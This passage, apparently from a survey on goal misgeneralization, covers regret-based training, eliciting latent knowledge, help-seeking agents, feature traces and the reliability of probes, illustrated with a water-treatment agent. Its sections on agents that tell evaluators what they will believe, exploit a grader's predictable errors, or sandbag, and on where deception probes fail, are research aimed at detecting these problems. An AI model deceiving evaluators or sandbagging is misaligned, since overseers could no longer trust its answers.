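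Designers rarely know the best possible reward, so the more realistic versions estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned in that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. As a result, the editing version did worse than ordinary training. A water agent that had never tried the slower treatment on contaminated water would cause the same problem, because its best recorded result would be poor.

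Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training eventually succeeded when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, but at lower proportions it still failed after 1.5 billion steps, over seven times the usual number. The format of the input also mattered. The main experiments encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one. When the dish also had just one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. This fits the earlier finding that networks are more likely to rely on features that are easy to extract.

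An adversary of this kind could also test a finished agent without anyone having to guess the proxy beforehand. It needs only a score for the true goal and a set of possible levels that includes distinguishing ones. When the agent is missing a variable, the set of levels is harder to supply than the score. The researchers suggest that developers could train in a simulator or a learned world model. But a simulated waterworks that leaves out the contaminant contains no distinguishing levels for a search to find. Designers would have the same problem if they used the agent's own world model as the simulator.

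When a policy is simple enough to read, designers may not need to search for failures. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy was a small decision tree and whose goal was always in the same corner during training. Reading the tree was enough to find the misgeneralization, and retraining with goals in random places corrected it.

### Retraining an agent that cannot tell the levels apart

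Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its level. The water agent cannot, since clear water looks the same to it whether or not it is contaminated. An appendix to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers such agents by considering only a set Φ of policies that the agent can carry out. These policies must act the same way in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Regret is now measured against the best policy in Φ, and the guarantee becomes

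max over Φ of V^R(·; deployment) − V^R(π; deployment) ≤ ε + g.

Here g is the lowest worst-case regret of any policy in Φ, minus the lowest deployment regret of any policy in Φ.

The earlier figures for the waterworks show what this means. Accepting clear water is worth 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is contaminated, while the slower treatment is worth 0.9 either way. An agent without a contaminant sensor has to accept clear water with the same probability p in both cases. Its regret is 0.1(1 − p) if the water is clean and 0.9p if it is contaminated. The larger of the two is lowest at p = 0.1, where both are 0.09. Ideal regret-based training would therefore produce an agent that uses the slower treatment 90% of the time:

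| Share of clear water that is contaminated | Always accept | Regret-trained agent | Best policy without a sensor | Best policy with a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Retraining can therefore help an agent that cannot represent the contaminant. It slightly reduces performance when most clear water is clean and prevents a large loss when much of it is not. The regret-trained agent falls short of the best policy without a sensor by exactly g in each case (0.045 and 0.04).

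The benefit also depends on an action being acceptable in both cases. Suppose instead that clean and contaminated water needed different treatments, each worth 1 for the right kind of water and 0 for the other. The regret-trained agent would choose between them at random and be wrong half the time. It would still satisfy the theorem, which compares it only with policies that also can't detect the contaminant. The researchers mention a refinement of the training rule that addresses g, but a better rule can't make an agent respond to a difference that its inputs don't contain.

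### When two goals fit every available test

Designers may have no test situation that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines this case for question-answering AI systems. In one example, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

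They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition available for training. This is stricter than the definition of a non-distinguishing level, which allows some policies to be optimal for the true goal but not for the proxy. The goals diverge substantially if, under some condition not available for training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

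Friedl and colleagues assume that training may produce any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, training may produce an agent that pursues Ũ outside S. They consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so nothing in training rules it out.

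For honest answers, U rewards saying what is most probably true, and Ũ rewards saying what the evaluator will believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside S, the environment is ambiguous between the two. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The same reasoning applies to behavioural tests, because a test limited to S cannot distinguish an honest agent from one that imitates the evaluator if both give the same answers throughout S.

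The conclusion is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, because then every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Suppose designers ask an agent whether each batch of water is contaminated and grade its answers with an instrument that always misses the contaminant in acidic water. If the agent can measure acidity, it earns the most reward by answering "no" for every acidic batch, contaminated or not.

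These theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They cover a more favourable case, in which the agent could have learned either goal, and do not strictly apply when the agent lacks a variable needed to represent the intended goal.

The main result shows that training may produce the wrong agent, not that it is likely to. It assumes that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the agents that do equally well. Theorem 1 likewise shows that a bad policy exists within the tolerance of training, not that training will find it. Real learners are more likely to learn some goals than others that fit the same data. In Cheese on a Dish, changing the number of channels for the dish changed how often ordinary training went wrong, although the rewards stayed the same. These differences help designers only if they can find out which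 goals their learner is more likely to learn.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to do this for small agents in mazes. The researchers trained 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different goal. The researchers then tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of objects from a set of 24. In each environment they ran 100 trials and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

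Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

The agents tended to choose objects that shared a salient feature with their training goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly chose crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly chose red objects.

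Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, when an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

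To predict these preferences from the training history alone, the researchers gave each object a value v that depends on its features. The model's probability that an agent reaches object a before object b is

e^v(a) / ( e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1 ),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on an object raises its value towards a fixed level, and part of the increase spills over to objects with similar features. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents, which set how strongly each feature drives learning and how much it spills over to the others. With the published values, an agent trained only on a red cross should reach a blue cross first in about 56% of trials against a red diamond, the diamond in about 12%, and neither in the rest.

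The model predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near ties. Excluding trials in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%. Both figures are for agents used to fit the model. However, when the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories and predicted those instead, the average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two stages much better than guessing did. What an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87.10% of pairs, while one that ignored everything but the last stage was correct in only 77.28%.

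This is good evidence that these agents' goals are predictable, and it partly answers the complaint that theorems don't establish likelihood. But all the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and the researchers trained only one agent for each history. Every object was a simple combination of a colour and a shape. The finding about shapes probably reflects this kind of image network and may not hold for others.

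The method also still needs distinguishing situations, because the researchers fitted their model to choices between objects that separate one feature from another. A developer could run such tests on many small, cheap agents and use the results to predict the behaviour of an expensive one, as long as the two kinds of agent learn alike, which nobody has yet shown. The researchers also chose the features in advance. Designers who had never thought of the contaminant would not list it, so their model could not predict that an agent would neglect it.

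### Agents that ask for help

If designers cannot find a situation before deployment that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, they can try to make the agent stop when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved and let it ask the expert what to do.

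In five versions, the agent asked whenever it seemed unsure how to act, for instance when its most probable action had a low probability. All five versions collected more coins than an agent that never asked, even when they asked rarely, and they did about equally well. But the agent seldom asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level. It usually asked later, after it had passed the coin and reached the end wall.

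Trinh and colleagues therefore tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. It did only slightly better than the methods based on uncertainty when applied to the raw screen, but clearly better when applied to the agent's own internal summary of the screen. Neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random, which did much better than the methods based on uncertainty and about as well as the anomaly detectors. This may be because more of the random requests came early in the level, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

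To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two more networks to decide when to call the expert, using the test levels themselves, which real designers could not do. Both networks did far better than every other method. The one that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the agent's internal summary, called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

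Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That would make CoinRun a case of a missing variable, at least in the late layer they examined. An earlier layer might still detect coins, as one did in a similar agent. The second network also may not have learned to detect any trace of the coin, because calling for help near ledges already worked well. The probe test suggested earlier would give better evidence.

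The results suggest that an agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to a variable it does not represent. The water agent will be equally confident about clear water whether or not the water is contaminated. An anomaly detector that receives only the agent's inputs has the same limitation as the penalties on unfamiliar behaviour discussed earlier.

Asking for help also requires a helper who can score the intended variable. The expert in CoinRun could do this because it had trained with moved coins. Trinh and colleagues did not include a penalty for asking for help in the agent's reward, because the burden of providing help differs so much between applications. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), introduces a public benchmark for deciding when to hand over control, with simulated experts in several kinds of environment. As in CoinRun, the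 agent has no contact with an expert in training but has to decide when to call one in new conditions.

At the waterworks, the designers can do the equivalent of asking at random by sending randomly chosen batches to the laboratory. If 20 batches are contaminated and the designers check 10% of all batches, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one, regardless of what the agent's world model leaves out. But by the time they catch it, some of the other batches will already have reached the town.

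## Finding a missing variable from unexplained feedback and internal states

The laboratory results that identify contaminated batches can also show that the agent is missing a variable, because cloudiness never predicts the results exactly. Misfit is a pattern in human feedback that cannot be explained by any goal the agent can represent. Designers can look for misfit in ordinary water, without creating a distinguishing situation. They can also look for the missing variable in the agent's internal states.

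### How well does any goal explain the feedback?

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues presented a way for a robot to detect when a person's physical correction fits its possible goals poorly, drawing on earlier work that judged how far to trust predictions of human behaviour. In a 2020 paper, they extended the method to demonstrations. In its opening example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table. The robot can consider several features of a path, but not distance to the table. An ordinary learner would adopt whichever of its possible goals fitted the push best, but this robot also estimates how good that fit is.

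The robot assumes that people tend to choose paths with a low cost. If C_θ(x) is the cost of path x under goal θ, the probability that a person chooses x is proportional to

e^(−β·C_θ(x)).

The person is equally likely to choose any path when β is 0, and almost always chooses the best one when β is very large. Learners usually treat β as a fixed number, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ by Bayes' rule. Suppose three paths have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some goal, and the person takes the worst. That choice has a 33% probability if β is 0 but only 9% if β is 1, so it is evidence for a low β. If a low β fits best whatever goal the robot considers, none of its goals explains the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. A robot with low confidence can ask for clarification, ignore the input or learn less from it.

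In a test of the idea, 12 people guided a real robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct goal with a high β. The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from the person, so when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, it spread its belief over all its goals and favoured the lowest values of β.

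The full calculation is too slow for corrections that people make while the arm is moving. In that case the robot compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / ( 2λ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ).

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the robot assumes people care about saving effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table can push straight down. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup a little does this inefficiently, so β̂ is low and the person probably wanted something else.

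In a study with 12 participants, the robot lacked the distance-to-table feature in one task and a feature for the cup's angle in another. A robot that ignored β treated every correction as meaningful and learned things nobody had tried to teach it. When a person turned the cup upright, it changed the weight it gave to distance from the table and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour in these two tasks, and there was no significant difference in tasks where the robot had the feature. Estimating β reduced this mistaken learning but did not teach the robot the right goal.

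### Misfit that looks like noise

The method failed when a feature the robot could represent also explained behavior caused by the missing one. From a different starting position, some people's paths kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their bodies. After one such demonstration, the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, so the robot became less confident when it considered all 12 paths.

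If a wrong goal explains the feedback fairly well, the robot will treat the unexplained part as slight noise. Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. A robot with a richer set of possible goals is more vulnerable, because some goal in the set will explain almost any single demonstration. Only many varied demonstrations can rule out all the wrong goals.

The water agent has the same problem. Cloudiness leaves 19% of the variance in the contaminant level unexplained, which an engineer might attribute to measurement error. If a factory discharged the contaminant only on weekdays and the agent also represented the day of the week, the unexplained share would shrink, even though the agent still had no variable for the contaminant. The share would be only 2% if the correlation between cloudiness and the contaminant were 0.99, and zero if it were perfect.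 With a perfect correlation, no analysis of the grades could reveal that a variable was missing.

A robot can also have low confidence when no feature is missing. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the best path by the robot's formula went straight down and then along the tabletop. The robot had the right feature but could not clearly identify the goal from a single demonstration. The researchers note that their method cannot tell whether the robot's goals or its assumptions about how people choose are wrong.

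### Grading the same case twice

Designers can distinguish noise from a missing variable by grading the same case more than once. Suppose 5% of clear water samples get a bad grade. The clear water may all be clean, with the laboratory making random errors on 5% of samples, or those 5% may really be contaminated. The agent learns to value clear water at 0.95 either way, and designers cannot tell which explanation is right from one grade per sample.

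Retesting the samples that failed can distinguish random laboratory errors from contamination. If the errors were random, 95% of these samples will pass the second time. If the samples are contaminated and the test is accurate, they will all fail again. Each sample that fails twice multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by 20.

The same approach works for numerical grades. If the contaminant level is 0.9X + u, where X is cloudiness and u has a variance of 0.19, and each grade adds a random error e, the agent's best prediction of the grade misses by u + e. A second grade of the same sample has a new e but the same u, so the covariance between the two misses is 0.19. If e also has a variance of 0.19, the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and grading about 30 samples twice gives an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. If e has nine times that variance, the correlation is only 0.1,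 and the designers need nearly 800 samples for the same chance.

Agreement between repeated grades does not prove that a variable is missing, because the agent may represent everything it needs but combine it badly, for instance by fitting a straight line to a curve. A stricter test uses two samples that put the agent's world model in the same state. If one keeps getting good grades and the other bad ones, no function of the represented variables can explain the difference. The grades must also be independent. Two graders who both dislike the smell of chlorine will agree for a reason unrelated to the contaminant.

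Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 12 people attempting the same task, which comes close to collecting repeated grades. When the task concerned the table, pooling made the robot more confident of the right goal, presumably because people's errors cancelled out. When it concerned distance from the body, the feature the robot was missing, pooling lowered the robot's confidence further. But these people may also have had different habits, so their demonstrations are not strictly repeats.

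### Probes that detect a correlate

The engineers who built this robot wrote its list of features by hand, so they could check the list for whatever a person seemed to care about, but nobody writes such a list for a neural network. A network that lacks a variable for the contaminant and one that encodes the contaminant but doesn't use it can produce the same pattern of grades that the learned goal doesn't explain. Designers have to examine a network's internal states to tell which kind it is.

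Engineers usually use the read-out test described earlier, training a probe on internal states recorded from samples with known contaminant levels. The probe is usually a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the internal state written as a long list of numbers.

A probe can repeat the agent's mistake by detecting only cloudiness. In ordinary water, such a probe can still account for 81% of the variance in the contaminant level.

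*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) demonstrated this with networks trained not to encode a concept. One network learned to detect number words such as "fifteen" in sentences that were all padded or all unpadded, so it had no reason to encode sentence length. Kumar, Tan and Sharma then trained a probe to tell long sentences from short ones. When length was unrelated to number words in the probe's data, its accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as they strengthened the link between the two, although the network still had no feature for length.

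They also proved that a probe may rely on a correlate even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof applies to probes that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the hardest examples. Suppose the hardest positive examples score 1 on both the concept and a correlate, and the hardest negative examples score −1 on both. A boundary based on the concept alone is 1 away from these examples, but one based equally on both features is 1.41 away. The probe will therefore use both, as long as examples where the two features disagree are easy enough to classify. So even if a water agent encodes the contaminant, a probe trained to detect it may partly measure cloudiness.

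In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found something similar in a widely used image network. They first trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each kind, they collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. Although the second probes were trained only on images without the object, they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. Much of a standard probe's accuracy may therefore come from things that tend to appear with the object.

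### Checks on a probe

The most direct remedy is to test the probe on data in which the variable and its correlate are unrelated. At the waterworks, engineers could add the contaminant to some clear samples and remove it from some cloudy ones. A probe that measures only cloudiness would then fail. Kumar and colleagues suggest a score for reliance on the correlate, based on the probe's accuracy in cases where the usual relationship does not hold. If a probe is right in 60% of such cases, and a probe trained on data without the correlation is right in 90%, the score is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33. A score of 0 would mean there is no sign that the probe relies on the correlate.

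The engineers must already suspect cloudiness to construct these samples. If the probe is tracking the day of the week instead, making cloudiness uninformative will not reveal that. A failed probe does not prove that the network lacks information about the contaminant, since the network may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

A control task checks for a different problem, a probe so flexible that it learns the answers itself. The engineers train the same kind of probe on samples with random labels. If it does nearly as well as it did with the real labels, its success is weak evidence about the network. This can happen because the internal state often contains far more numbers than there are labelled examples. With 100 training images per object, the probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues separated the training images perfectly for all 148 objects. But a control task does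 not detect correlates, because a probe that measures cloudiness will still do much better on the real labels than on random ones.

Researchers can also check by altering the internal state itself, as in the choice test described earlier. One version uses a probe to find the directions that encode a concept, deletes them, and tests whether the network does worse at its task. Kumar and colleagues applied it to networks that did not use the concept, so the deletion should not have hurt their performance. But when the concept correlated with the task, the method also deleted information the task needed, and on some data the networks eventually did no better than guessing. Someone relying on this test would have wrongly concluded that the networks used the concept.

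Swapping in an internal state from another real case, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese in their mazes, is safer because it does not depend on a probe. For the water agent, engineers would need two samples that were equally cloudy but had different contaminant levels. If swapping the agent's internal states between the two samples never changes what it predicts or does, the agent is not using the contaminant level, even if a probe can recover it.

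### Probes on new data

Most of this evidence concerns small language models and image classifiers. Larger language models have probably learned a wider range of concepts, but probes trained on them often do badly on new data too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes for the truth of a statement failed on simple changes such as negation, which led some researchers to suspect that the probes had found something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that on medical questions, such probes mostly still work when the formality of the language changes, but fail under negation and when the questions come from a different exam.

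Probes for other properties have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for how well someone writes in a foreign language performed 37.9% worse on unfamiliar data, apparently because they had learned to rely on the language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform worse on long inputs and long conversations.

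A change of model seems to affect probes less than a change of data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on base models from four families to detect harmful requests, then applied them to later models built from each. The probes stayed about as accurate, even though the direction that encodes harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

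None of these failures shows that the model lacks the variable. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated this with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios to tell deceptive responses from honest ones, then tested it on other kinds of deception. Their measure is the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. On one test set the probe scored 0.87. It did worse on two others, one about reports of insider trading and one about sandbagging, which is deliberately underperforming:

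| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the test set | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Trained on the test set's own kind of data | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The last row suggests that the internal states already contained the information. The first probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play but not elsewhere. For the second row, Yoo and Skapars split the internal states into 100 components and kept about 14 that helped on the new data. For the third, a language model described each component and judged how well it would generalize, without seeing the test data. This helped a lot in one case and only a little in the other.

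Engineers could use the same comparison on the water agent. If a probe trained on ordinary water fails on unusual water, they can train a new one on unusual water. If the new probe succeeds, the network probably encodes the contaminant and the first probe was at fault. They would have to make sure the unusual water has no correlates of its own that the new probe could rely on. Yoo and Skapars also did not intervene on the components to check that they carry the information their descriptions suggest.

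### A policy that people can read

Designers would not need probes if they could read the agent's policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a thesis by Sascha Marton, describes the agent mentioned earlier, whose policy was a small decision tree. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal and the lava never moved, and the agent solved the task every time.

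Each branch of the tree tests whether a particular object is on a particular square near the agent. This showed Marton that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, and so follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to go around the lava or look for the goal. Marton predicted that the agent would fail if the objects moved, and it did get stuck when the goal and lava were in new places. Neural networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen this by inspecting their weights. When Marton retrained the tree with random positions, it contained rules for finding the goal.

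This agent had the goal square available as an input, so the variable was unused rather than missing. A decision tree would reveal a missing variable just as clearly. If every branch of the waterworks policy tests cloudiness, a reader who has thought of the contaminant can easily see that the policy ignores it.

A large network is much harder to read this way. The tree was readable because it was small and its inputs were already named objects. A network that works from images or text has to build its own variables, which have no labels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe continuing disagreement over whether single neurons correspond to human concepts any better than arbitrary combinations of neurons do.

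Converting a trained network into a tree is not a reliable solution. On a pendulum-balancing task, Marton's neural network scored −191, where higher is better, and a tree trained directly on the task scored −323. Two trees trained to imitate the network scored −854 and −1,251. Someone reading one of these imitation trees would be studying a much worse policy than the network's, and might find faults the network doesn't have or miss faults it does have.

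### Teaching the missing feature

Once designers have found misfit, they can try to add the missing feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, built a robot that asks for help when its confidence β falls below a threshold. The robot asks the person to teach only the missing feature, because more demonstrations of the task would mix information about that feature with information about everything else the person wants.

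The person does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that the feature gets steadily weaker along the way, so every pair of points on the trace is a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average length in their experiments, yields 741 comparisons. A small neural network φ learns from them by treating the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as

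e^φ(s) / ( e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′) ).

The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero, then uses the correction it could not explain to update that weight.

The researchers compared this with a standard method that learns a reward from whole demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature: distance from the laptop, the table or the person. The reward learned through feature traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried. Twelve volunteers, all with technical backgrounds, also taught the three features in a simulator, using 10 traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained ones, and rewards built on them still beat the standard method, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real robot.

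The volunteers knew which feature to teach because the researchers had told them. A person who has just pushed a robot away may not know exactly what bothered them, or may be unable to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Bobu and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to learn features from positions and orientations at once, because the two were correlated in the robot's raw data, so they used only one kind at a time.

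A follow-up paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), describes a method that lets people teach a robot every feature from scratch before it learns how to combine them. The method usually beat the standard one, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

Feature traces work only if the robot's raw data already depend on the missing feature. This robot received the positions of its own joints and of the objects around it, which were enough to compute its distance from the laptop. The water agent has no such data about the contaminant. If its designers showed it a series of samples from contaminated to clean, and the samples also became clearer, it would learn cloudiness again. If they kept the cloudiness constant, its readings would not change along the series, so it would learn nothing.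 The designers would at least learn from that failure that they need to install a sensor, because more teaching will not help.
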